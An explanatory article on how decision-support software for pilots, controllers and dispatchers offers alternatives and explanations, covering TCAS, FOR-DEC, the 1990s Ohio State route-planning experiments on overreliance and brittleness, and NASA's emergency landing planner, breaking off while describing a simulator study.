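# Alternatives and explanations in AI decision support for pilots, air traffic controllers and dispatchers

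## What it means to offer alternatives and give reasons

Decision support in aviation is software that helps a pilot, an air traffic controller or an airline dispatcher choose what to do next. It may propose a route around a storm, an airport to land at when the aircraft cannot reach the planned one, or a heading that keeps two aircraft apart. Some programs follow hand-written rules, others use optimisation to search for the best answer, and newer ones learn from data. A human operator still makes the decision and is responsible for it.

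Such software can offer alternatives and explanations, and both matter a good deal to the operator. The program's recommendation is the course of action it marks as best. Alternatives are workable courses other than the recommendation or the one the operator already has in mind. An explanation is information about why the program recommends one course or does not recommend another.

People under pressure often fail to think of alternatives themselves. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) opens with Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, which left Crete for Hannover on 12 July 2000 and could not retract its landing gear. The extended gear increased fuel consumption, so the crew decided to divert to Vienna. They kept to that plan even after the copilot's figures showed less fuel than expected, although there were airports along the way. The engines stopped,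 and the captain glided the aircraft to a landing 600 metres short of the runway, with a few minor injuries. The Austrian accident report listed "a lack of developing alternative strategies to overcome the fuel problem" among the causes.

### Who decides, and how fast

A pilot's hardest choice of this kind is usually whether to divert, which means landing at an airport other than the planned destination. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the common causes are technical failures, medical emergencies and bad weather, and that pilots' current tools for diversions are often cumbersome and not connected to one another. The crew generally has minutes to decide, though a fire on board may leave almost no time.

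Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart, called the separation minimum. En route, under radar, two aircraft must commonly be either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of this separation. Controllers typically detect a conflict some minutes ahead and resolve it by telling a crew to turn, climb, descend or change speed.

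Dispatchers work in the airline's operations centre. They plan the route and fuel before departure, follow the flight in the air, and suggest changes to the crew. They may have hours to plan a flight, but they have much less time when a line of thunderstorms is growing across the route of one already in the air.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, calls the last layer collision avoidance in its *ACAS Guide* (2025). This layer applies when airspace design and the controller's instructions have both failed to keep two aircraft apart, leaving only seconds to act.

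### From a warning to a new plan

Decision support software varies in how much it leaves the operator to decide. Suppose a passenger on a flight from Madrid to Warsaw shows signs of a heart attack over southern Germany. At a minimum, the software could put a red mark beside Munich to warn that a thunderstorm is nearing the airport, and leave the captain to draw her own conclusions. It could instead give a single instruction, "divert to Nuremberg", or rank Nuremberg, Stuttgart and Munich in a list that shows the flying time, runway length and weather for each.

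A more capable program also lets the captain test her own ideas. If she asks about flying to Zurich, which was not on the program's list, it works out the arrival time and remaining fuel and marks any obstacle. Finally, the captain may want to change the criteria. If she enters that a cardiac unit close to the airport matters more than five minutes of flying time, a program that can re-plan draws up a new list.

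Each step requires something that the previous one does not. A ranked list is of little use if all its options share the same weakness, such as three airports under one storm. A "what if" function has to evaluate plans that the program did not make, including poor ones. Re-planning requires criteria that the operator can see and edit, and a program that already has the relevant data. An operator cannot add hospitals as a criterion, for example, if the database has no hospitals in it. The diversion assistant that Zhang and colleagues built for their research is fairly far along these steps, since it marks up to three airports and lets pilots change the criteria it uses to mark them.

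However, giving more alternatives and explanations is not always better. The best-known decision support system in the cockpit gives pilots only one instruction, and its designers had good reasons for this.

### One instruction, no reasons

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio devices that reply with identity and altitude, and estimates the time left until the closest point of approach, the moment at which two aircraft will be nearest each other. The formula in the FAA booklet on the system (the FAA is the US aviation regulator) is short:

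time in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two jets 9 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 36 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") when about 48 seconds remain and a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre, at about 35. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, the thresholds are 25 and 15 seconds.

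To choose the manoeuvre, TCAS first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming in each case that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then brings the aircraft to 1,500 feet per minute. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point, unless that path crosses the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction also gives enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude). It then considers the advisories available in the chosen direction and generally picks the mildest one that still gives enough separation.

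TCAS generates and compares alternatives but does not show them to the crew. The pilots hear "Climb, climb" and see the other aircraft's position on a display, but they get no explanation of why climbing is better than descending.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system, gives pilots one instruction rather than a list of options, partly because they have so little time. With 15 seconds available, five of them allotted to the pilot's reaction, nobody can read through alternatives. Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate the protection". Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) also note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that manoeuvres should stay simple enough for pilots to understand and carry out in high-stress situations. Pilots can misinterpret even a single instruction. An older advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust",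 always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, yet some pilots increased it. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced it with "Level off, level off", which often requires a larger change in vertical speed than is needed to avoid the other aircraft but is much harder to misread.

One reason the collision-avoidance system TCAS gives pilots a single instruction instead of a menu is that it has to coordinate with the other aircraft. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the first to select "up" sends the second a message that restricts it to "down". A menu would break this arrangement, because two crews with a free choice might both climb. The FAA therefore requires pilots to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they have the other aircraft definitely in sight. In the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July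 2002, one crew manoeuvred opposite to its advisory.

The instruction is still not infallible. The safety study that the FAA cites estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS issues only warnings, not resolution advisories. How much a warning helps depends on how early it comes. In 2025, 67 people died in a collision near Washington's Reagan airport. According to the president of the US pilots' union, investigators found that a display fed by other aircraft's position broadcasts would have given the airliner's crew about a minute to identify the traffic, instead of the 19 seconds they had. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) reports his statement.

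ACAS X has begun to replace TCAS. TCAS uses a large set of if-then rules, and Katz and colleagues explain that changing any of them can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X derives its alerts by optimisation from a probabilistic model of where the other aircraft may go, and weighs safety against needless alerts. The European Union (2025) now accepts the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an equal option to TCAS version 7.1 on larger turbine aeroplanes. Little changes for the pilot, since ACAS Xa selects from the same vertical advisories. The calculation behind "Climb, climb" is even harder for a person to state as a reason than it was with TCAS, but regulators accepted ACAS Xa because it was extensively validated before it entered service.

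That arrangement suits a narrow task that engineers can simulate exhaustively. It works less well for a crew with twenty minutes and several airports within reach. Nobody can test every combination of illness, weather and fuel beforehand, the captain may have information that the program lacks, and the crew has time to ask questions.

### Four things an operator may want to know

A request for an explanation is vague, and a program that meets it in one sense may fail it in another. (European aviation rules also give explainability its own legal definition.) The captain over southern Germany might first want to know what the program took into account, such as whether it used the latest weather report for Nuremberg or one from an hour ago, and whether it considered hospitals at all. A screen can show this without a written explanation. In the assistant built by Zhang and colleagues, the criteria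 head the columns, and yellow and red highlights show where an airport barely meets a criterion or fails it. Transparency is the general word for how much of a system's inputs, reasoning and expected results the operator can see.

A list of inputs does not explain why the program recommended Nuremberg. The captain needs to know which inputs decided the choice, such as a flying time eight minutes shorter than to Stuttgart. She also needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the recommendation. Suppose the program ranked the airports by flying time alone, and a separate text generator then wrote "Nuremberg has excellent cardiac care". That may be true, but it played no part in the ranking, and a captain who relied on it would wrongly believe that the program had checked cardiac care.

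Often, though, the operator already prefers one option and asks why the program did not choose it. A captain who asks "Why not Munich?" needs a comparison between Munich and the program's choice. One useful answer is a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have had to be different. For example, Munich would have ranked first if the storm had been thirty minutes further away. The captain can then see how close the decision was and what to monitor.

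A program can also show how sure it is of a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues find the research on this more encouraging than the research on explanations in general, since several studies report that people rely on a system more appropriately when it displays its confidence. The display helps only if its figures are well calibrated, so that about 80 in every 100 recommendations marked "80% sure" turn out sound. Models can be wrong with high confidence, and the display then misleads operators when they most need it.

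### FOR-DEC

Airlines had a method for weighing options long before this software arrived. In autumn 1992 Lufthansa set up a working group with DLR, the German aerospace centre, to make good teamwork in the cockpit teachable. Out of it came FOR-DEC, which Hörmann (1994), in *FOR-DEC*, presented as a framework for training airline pilots in judgement. The letters stand for six steps, each tied to a question:

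- Facts: what is the matter?
- Options: what could we do?
- Risks and benefits: what speaks for each option?
- Decision: which option do we take?
- Execution: how do we divide up the work, and in what order?
- Check: is the plan still holding up?

The hyphen in FOR-DEC marks a pause in which the crew asks, before deciding, whether anything essential is missing. Soll and colleagues list Lufthansa, Austrian Airlines and Air Europa among the airlines that use the method, and German nuclear power plants require it in exceptional events. British Airways teaches a similar method called DODAR.

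FOR-DEC is widely used, but how well it works is less certain. Soll and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had evaluated how useful any of these schemes were in real flights. Their own evidence is a short questionnaire, prompted by experienced pilots' remarks during simulator sessions. One instructor, for example, had complained that pilots use the scheme more to justify a decision than to make one. The questionnaire was passed from colleague to colleague by e-mail, and 14 German-speaking pilots answered, most of them captains. All 14 said they had used FOR-DEC successfully. They found it helpful in complex situations and when there was enough time, but a hindrance when the answer was plain, as with a fire on board and an airport close by. One added that he had more often failed to use FOR-DEC when he should have than used it when he shouldn't have. So few self-reports can't establish how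 well FOR-DEC works, but they fit the point about time that TCAS illustrates.

FOR-DEC also makes it easy to see at which step a program enters the crew's work. A weather display helps with the facts. A ranked list that shows its criteria covers the options and some of the risks and benefits. A bare recommendation starts the crew at the decision, after the hyphen, and leaves them to reason backwards from an answer they've been given.

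### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Operators can err by following decision support software when it is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). How often they accept its recommendations is not enough to judge the software by, because that rate does not separate the two errors.

In an invented example, a program makes 100 recommendations, 70 sound and 30 faulty, and three operators each decide whether to accept or reject each one. A decision counts as right if the operator accepts a sound recommendation or rejects a faulty one.

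| Operator | Sound, accepted | Faulty, accepted | Right decisions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70 | 100% |
| B | 60 | 6 | 84 | 66% |
| C | 46 | 20 | 56 | 66% |

Operator A accepts everything and so is right as often as the program. B rejects 10 sound recommendations, which is underreliance, and accepts 6 faulty ones, which is overreliance, but still makes 14 more correct decisions than A, with a much lower acceptance rate. C has the same acceptance rate as B but does worse than the program alone. Results like C's are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues report that in controlled studies a person and an AI system together often perform worse than one of them alone. B is closer to the goal, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call appropriate reliance, in which the overseer intervenes on erroneous outputs and trusts the system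 when it works well.

Even the number of right decisions makes B look slightly better than it is. Every error counts the same, although one faulty diversion may do more harm than ten needless rejections. Rejecting a bad recommendation also counts as a right decision, but it helps only if the operator has a better alternative.

Zhang and colleagues call the results of explanations so far mixed and warn that explanations tend to induce blind trust, even among experts. A fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept both sound and faulty recommendations, and a trial that measured only acceptance would then look successful. Researchers can detect this problem only if they know which recommendations were faulty. That is often impossible to establish in daily service, so the more informative experiments introduce errors deliberately.

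## Alternative routes for airline flights

Rerouting an airliner around thunderstorms is a good task for testing how people respond to a faulty recommendation, because there are usually many workable routes, the weather keeps changing, and a bad route can look reasonable on a map. In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and their colleagues built three versions of a flight-planning program and gave it to airline pilots. The researchers knew that the program would recommend a poor route on one of the four test flights. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) report the results in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

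### What a route planner has to weigh

A crew or dispatcher who needs a new plan can change the aircraft's altitude, speed, route or destination, but choosing among the combinations is hard. A longer NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, lists what the planner has to know: the aircraft's position, weight and fuel consumption, the weather on every route being considered, passengers' connections, crew availability, the state of the airports, and the plans of other aircraft that might get in the way.

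Some of the limits are fixed, such as the minimum runway length an aircraft needs to land. Others are flexible. For example, 33,000 feet was an altitude for eastbound flights over the continental United States, but a controller could let a westbound flight use it if there was no oncoming traffic. Safety, fuel, time and comfort also conflict with one another, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear how human planners trade them off.

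Their list also includes a measure of how uncertain the weather forecast is. The program that the pilots used had no such measure.

### One program in three versions

The program, called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, ran on two colour screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either as it was or as forecast for an hour later. The other listed each leg of the route with its altitude, winds and turbulence. At the bottom of that second screen, the pilot could compare up to four routes by arrival time, flying time, distance and fuel left on landing. In all three versions the computer worked out the altitudes that would burn least fuel. The versions differed in who came up with the route:

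- **Sketching.** The pilot clicked on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and times.
- **Constraints.** The pilot could still sketch, but could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept. The computer then found the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic.** The computer proposed a route unasked as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It allowed no turbulence and no precipitation, and kept the planned destination. The pilot could still change the constraints or sketch a route of his own.

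Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version, trained them for about 90 minutes, and gave everyone the same four flights in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the record includes what they considered as well as what they chose.

### Two flights with sound recommendations

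On the first flight, from Portland towards the Chicago area, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way. All 30 pilots went north around it. Nine of the ten pilots in both the constraints group and the automatic group took the computer's northern route, but only two of those who sketched did. Six of those who sketched went further north and stayed farther from the storm.

Layton and colleagues trace this difference to one waypoint, where sketchers had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. When they zoomed in to choose the next leg, they saw that the direct one passed close to the storm and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most pilots in the other two groups had no need to zoom in on that waypoint. They looked at the finished route on the national map,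 checked the fuel and time, and found it acceptable.

The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic recommendations would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that the first flight would bring out this effect. They remark that they made the same mistake as the pilots in the automatic group.

Some sketchers chose inefficient routes. Two left the original route one waypoint later than they should have, which wasted fuel. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, the storm looked smaller to the south, and four of the ten sketchers went that way. They met headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than on the northern route. Three pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind display. Nine pilots in the constraints group and all ten in the automatic group went north.

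In the cases so far, the computer proposed efficient routes that people had missed, as intended. Its proposals also discouraged people from looking more closely at the weather, but this did no harm because the routes were sound.

### The flight to San Antonio

The third flight had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered along much of the route, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The researchers used real weather data and chose this case because the computer handled it badly.

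Required to avoid all turbulence and precipitation, the computer chose an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and very near the forecast position of an intense storm. The forecast showed a gap between the two storms, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these could have merged before the aircraft got through. The computer could not account for this because it treated the forecast as fact.

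If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer instead proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues consider clearly better. A pilot who asked for the smoothest possible flight got the more dangerous route, which would be smooth only if the forecast was exactly right.

One sketcher chose the eastern route, as did three pilots in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. The table compares these numbers with those for the other flights. For the flights to Joliet and New Orleans, it counts everyone who passed the storm on the same side as the computer's recommended route. The sketchers never saw a recommendation, so their column shows how many chose a similar route on their own.

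| Flight | Computer's route | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Chicago area | Sound | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Sound | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Sound | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In describing the San Antonio result, Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but the counts were only four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least this wide would occur about 30% of the time if the choice of version had no effect. The fixed order also weakens the result, because the automatic group had already seen two sound recommendations before the poor one, which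 may have made them more trusting.

The records of what the pilots said and did are more convincing than the count. Few, if any, of the pilots in the automatic group could have pressed "accept" out of laziness, because nine of the ten worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several pilots in the automatic group reached the wrong answer in the same way. They saw the eastern route first, then drew up the western one and rejected it only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. With no other candidate in mind, they went back to the eastern route without asking how reliable the forecast around it was.

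One of these pilots compared the eastern route with the original by time, fuel and turbulence before he looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it and accepted the computer's recommendation. He told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

In this strategy, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, people discard an option as soon as it fails on one criterion, instead of weighing all its strengths and weaknesses against those of the others. It can lead to poor choices even when no computer is involved. The sketcher who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, so he turned east, and each later choice took him further along the bad route. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also used the forecast for a part of the flight he would reach almost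 at once, where the current weather showed no storms.

Another participant who sketched a route avoided the gap by going east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. Keeping pilots involved in the planning reduced the number who picked the worst route, but it didn't guarantee that they would pick a good one.

### Brittleness

Software is brittle when it works well in the situations its designers anticipated but fails badly in others. Brittle software often gives no sign that it has reached a situation they didn't anticipate. The San Antonio recommendation appeared on the same map as the good recommendations before it, with equally neat figures for time and fuel.

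Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) distinguish several causes of brittleness in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, or misjudge how their program will behave in it. They may knowingly use a simplified model because a better one would cost too much or take too long, or they may make a programming mistake. The usual protection against all of these is to leave the final decision to an expert. The paper's experiments show that this protection is weaker than it sounds, because an early recommendation can change how the expert sees the situation and so weaken the judgement that was supposed to catch the error.

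The 1997 paper combines the results from the 30 pilots with those from 27 airline dispatchers, who had taken part in an identical experiment described in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that, in both professions, an early recommendation affected how people assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives, and that a poor recommendation could strongly push them towards a poor decision.

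Layton and colleagues accept that overreliance occurred but think the label is too shallow to help a designer, because it suggests that the pilots trusted the computer too much and need to be told to trust it less. The recordings show more specifically that sketching a route had prompted pilots to look closely at a risky part of it, and that being given a finished route removed this prompt. A warning to "stay alert" would not have restored it.

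### A true reason that left out the problem

The briefing for pilots in the automatic group partly explained the proposed route, saying it was "based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation". This explanation was faithful, because it named the rule that had produced the route, but it didn't mention that the rule assumed the forecast was correct. A pilot could understand the explanation, check it against the map, find it correct, and still fly into the gap.

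It would have been more useful to explain that the route stays clear only if both storms develop as forecast. A counterfactual explanation might have given the distance either storm would have to drift before the western route became the better choice. The Test Bed could produce neither explanation, however it was worded, because it had never calculated what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

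Another difficulty with computer-made plans, according to Smith and colleagues, is that programs and people may plan in very different ways. ABSTRIPS, a planning program from 1974, starts with the requirements that nothing can change and makes a complete plan around them before filling in the details. If the details don't work out, it goes back and tries another plan. In a study of how people plan a day's errands, however, participants worked on the broad plan and the details at the same time, and took opportunities as they noticed them. Smith and colleagues suspect that people may find it hard to accept plans from a strictly top-down program, or its explanations for them.

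### Show more than one route?

Without the computer's proposals, pilots missed headwinds and burned extra fuel. Instead of removing the proposals, Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it. The pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might then ask which is better if the forecast is wrong, as sketching had prompted pilots to do.

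Layton and colleagues offer this as speculation, and the San Antonio flight gives some reason for doubt. Most pilots in the automatic group had drawn up a second route, and four still chose the worse one. Showing two routes side by side helps only if the pilot compares them on the factors that matter, and a screen that highlights turbulence but doesn't show forecast uncertainty can lead pilots to the same mistake. Layton and colleagues also warn that people might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one that the computer missed.

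The other proposals deal with the display and how people work. The screen should show clearly whether the weather is current or forecast. An alert could point out important data that the user hasn't looked at, such as winds. A dispatcher and a crew could also check each other's routes for errors.

The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, shows why people also need to be able to create their own routes. A single storm near Dallas was drifting slowly northeast. Passing it to the north was shorter, but pilots are taught to stay upwind of thunderstorms, which here meant going south. The southern route took three minutes longer and used 368 more pounds of fuel, about 2%. Ten of the 30 pilots thought staying away from the storm was worth the extra time and fuel. Seventeen went north, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues accept all these choices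 as reasonable and say there is no objective way to decide who was right, but a program that offers only its own best route makes the choice for every pilot in advance.

Zhang and colleagues call this 1990s work the closest predecessor of their own later experiment with 32 pilots. They point out that its comparison is limited to three versions with increasing automation, so it doesn't include a program that helps throughout the flight without recommending anything.

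### Tools for airlines

Several tools have since brought computer-generated routes into airlines' daily work. NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes, which American Airlines began testing in its operations centre in 2012, calculates how much time a flight already in the air would save by going straight to a waypoint further along its route. If a storm blocks the straight line, the program adds one or two turning points to avoid it. It alerts the dispatcher only if the new route would still save more than a set number of minutes. The screen shows the time saved and any conflicts or congested airspace on the new route, and the dispatcher can alter the route and see how the figures change.

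NASA's Traffic Aware Planner runs a similar search for pilots on a tablet in the cockpit. It looks for a better route, a better altitude, or both, and shows the time and fuel each option would save. It also checks its proposals against nearby traffic, since a controller is unlikely to approve a request that creates a conflict. Alaska Airlines has tried it on regular flights. The airline's dispatchers use Flyways, a commercial program from Air Space Intelligence that proposes new routes for them to accept or decline.

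More than one person often has to agree to a new route. The pilot may know that the ride is rough, while the dispatcher knows which passengers will miss their connections, and the controller has to approve the change. In *Cooperative Automation Supporting Pilot-Dispatch Negotiation of Enroute Trajectory Change Requests*, Idris, Harrison and Wing study how automation could support that negotiation. The negotiation could provide the second look that the 1990s researchers wanted, as long as the pilot and dispatcher don't both rely on the same faulty forecast.

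Savings in time and fuel are the natural reasons to give for a new route, because an airline cares about them and can check them. They show what the operator gains if all goes well, but not how sure the program is of the weather, which was the information missing on the flight to San Antonio.

The FAA put its first artificial intelligence system for managing airspace into service in September 2026, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) in *GURU*. They relay the agency's description that the system adds to existing traffic management tools and that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Giving controllers that responsibility doesn't show whether they will notice a poor proposal, since the pilots in the Ohio State experiment were also responsible for their decisions.

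### What dispatchers accept

Once a tool is in daily use, an airline can easily count how many of its proposals dispatchers or pilots accept, but that count doesn't separate sound proposals from faulty ones. In the Ohio State results, the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted 30 of 40 proposals, or 75%, if going the computer's way around the storm counts as acceptance. That figure includes the four pilots who chose to fly between two severe storms, although the rate alone would suggest a useful tool.

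The ten refusals are just as mixed. Six came from pilots who turned down the poor route to San Antonio. Three came from pilots flying to New Orleans who declined the northern route and made a different but reasonable choice. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate might count all of these refusals as missed savings and try to persuade pilots to accept more.

Dispatchers may also refuse a proposed route for reasons that have little to do with its quality. They may be busy with another flight, or the proposal may arrive too late for the crew to request it. A controller may then refuse a route that the dispatcher has accepted, so the fuel saving on an accepted proposal is an estimate until the aircraft has flown the route. To learn whether people catch the tool's errors, an airline would have to review individual proposals, including the accepted ones, and compare the weather forecast with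 the weather that followed.

### When a program should hold back

A program could also withhold a questionable route. Layton and colleagues suggested that if a route came too close to a developing storm, the Test Bed could warn the pilot or not show the route at all.

GURU, a system from the American company MSBAI, applies a similar idea to a newer hazard, debris from spacecraft falling back through airspace. The number of flights affected is likely to grow, since US policy now aims for more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. In GURU, models trained on data may propose an action, but separate rules check it against hard limits and can veto it. A validated calculation, such as a physical simulation, then determines whether the action is safe, and a human approves anything with serious consequences. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a trained model's confidence can't replace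 these checks, especially in conditions absent from its training data.

There is still little evidence for this in air traffic. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the system, demonstrated the chain from radar data to avoidance in stages, on a single reentry in 2026. They say airspace decision support has less evidence behind it than their engineering simulations and space operations.

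A veto also blocks only routes that break its rules. The eastern route to San Antonio would have passed a check for turbulence and precipitation, since the computer had used those same limits to select it. To block it, the rules would have needed a safety margin for forecast errors, wide enough to stop the bad route but not so wide that it also blocked good ones. If good routes were blocked, the pilot would again have to sketch a route around the storm, which in the experiment led to extra fuel use and overlooked headwinds.

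## Planners that rank airports for an emergency landing

After serious damage, the crew has to choose an airport as well as a route, and the aircraft may no longer turn, climb or slow down normally. On 19 July 1989, an engine on United flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago, broke apart and cut the hydraulic lines, disabling the control surfaces. With help from a DC-10 instructor who happened to be on board, the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

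The accident helped motivate research on adaptive controllers, which let a pilot fly a damaged aircraft with the ordinary stick. These controllers do not help the crew decide where to land, and damage makes a pilot's intuition about the options less reliable. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) describes a NASA program that ranks runways within seconds.

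### Finding the paths

The planner starts from the aircraft's position, speed, heading and altitude, and from its flight envelope, meaning the speeds, bank angles and rates of descent that the damaged aircraft can still manage. It also considers the runways within reach and everything between them and the aircraft. A route can cross storms, icing, turbulence, towns and restricted airspace at added risk, but it cannot pass through terrain.

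The researchers first divided the airspace into blocks a mile square and 1,000 feet thick. Searching the resulting two to three million blocks took too long, and the paths zigzagged from block to block. Every turn in a damaged aircraft adds risk, so the zigzags made some good routes look worse than they were.

On a flat map, the shortest way around an obstacle runs in straight lines from corner to corner. The planner therefore draws lines between the aircraft, the corners of the obstacles and the runway, and discards most of those that could not belong to a shortest path. It also adds lines that cross an obstacle on the map, because the aircraft may be able to pass above, below or through it. A*, a standard search method, then searches this network, always extending the path with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost.

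For each point on a path, the planner also tracks the altitudes the aircraft can reach. Suppose an aircraft at 20,000 feet can no longer maintain altitude and loses between 100 and 300 feet per nautical mile. After 20 nautical miles, it will be between 14,000 and 18,000 feet. If a layer of icing extends up to 15,000 feet, the aircraft can still pass over it, between 15,000 and 18,000 feet. If the icing extends up to 19,000 feet, the aircraft can't pass over it, so the planner rejects that path.

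### How the risks add up

The planner calculates the chance of success for each stage of the flight by multiplying several factors. For the flight to the airport, it takes the chance of keeping control over one nautical mile and raises it to the power of the distance, so longer routes score worse. It multiplies the chance per mile by 0.9 if the weather is light and by 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, if it is extreme. It also applies a factor of 0.99 per mile for the possibility that the damage gets worse, and another factor for each turn.

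Cloud and visibility matter most on the approach. The cloud factor is 1 if the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude, where the crew must abandon the approach if they cannot see the runway. The factor falls steadily to 0 as the cloud base drops to that altitude. The visibility factor falls from 1 at three miles to 0 at half a mile.

The runway needs about 40 feet of length for every knot of speed over the ground at touchdown. An aircraft approaching at 170 knots into a 20-knot headwind therefore needs 6,000 feet, and a 4,500-foot runway gets a factor of 0.75. Runway width, landing speed and crosswind have similar factors. If the airport has no emergency services, the planner also squares the chance of a safe landing, which turns 0.9 into 0.81.

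An invented example with two airports shows how such figures can supply a reason:

| Airport | Flight there | Approach | Landing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.941 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.931 |

Airport A ranks first because the flight there is safer, even though its approach is worse. This explanation is faithful because the planner used these numbers to produce the ranking.

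The actual planner, however, doesn't rank airports by the chance of success alone. Meuleau and colleagues measure risk in expected deaths, which they calculate for each stage:

expected deaths = people at risk × (1 − chance of success)

The planner counts only the people on board as at risk during the flight and the landing. For the approach, it also counts everyone living in a tenth of a square mile below. The published description gives a formula for each stage but not for the total, so the example adds the results for the stages.

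With 150 people on board and nobody under either approach, A comes to 150 × (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 9 expected deaths and B to 150 × (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 10.5, so A still ranks first. If the approach to A crosses a suburb with 5,000 inhabitants per square mile, another 500 people are at risk there. Expected deaths from the approach rise to 650 × 0.03 = 19.5 and the total for A to 24, so B ranks first. The two airports tie at 500 inhabitants per square mile. A planner of this kind could therefore give a counterfactual explanation with little extra computation: "A would have ranked first if fewer than 500 people per square mile lived under its approach."

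The figures are much more trustworthy for ranking airports than as forecasts. The planner calculates that an undamaged airliner has only a 35% chance of getting through ten miles of light weather, which airliners do every day. Meuleau and colleagues concede that the factor for light weather may be too low, but it steers the planner away from storms, as they wanted. They describe the risk model as "a rough means of ranking alternatives" and did not intend to show pilots the numbers.

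Newer planners consider additional criteria. The planner in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) searches for a path that disrupts the dense traffic around airports as little as possible, while also accounting for risk to people on the ground. Each added criterion is another possible reason why a captain's preferred airport ranked second.

### Five crews in a simulator

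In 2010 the NASA team built the planner into a full-motion airliner simulator. By then they had replaced the corner-to-corner network with 1,000 scattered points, each linked to its 100 nearest neighbours, and added a second search to smooth the result. The list appeared in under six seconds, on the small screen where pilots already enter their routes. Each entry showed the runway, its length, and the distance and direction to it, with codes underneath for the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling. When a pilot selected an entry, its route appeared on the navigation display, and the crew could edit it like any other route.

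In *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues report on five crews of professional airline pilots who each spent two days in the simulator. In each of 16 runs, the researchers introduced damage to the left wing or the tail a few minutes into cruise. The crew then chose a runway and usually flew on until they landed or lost control. They had either the full planner, a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, or a list that used the risk model but ignored weather on the way and offered no route.

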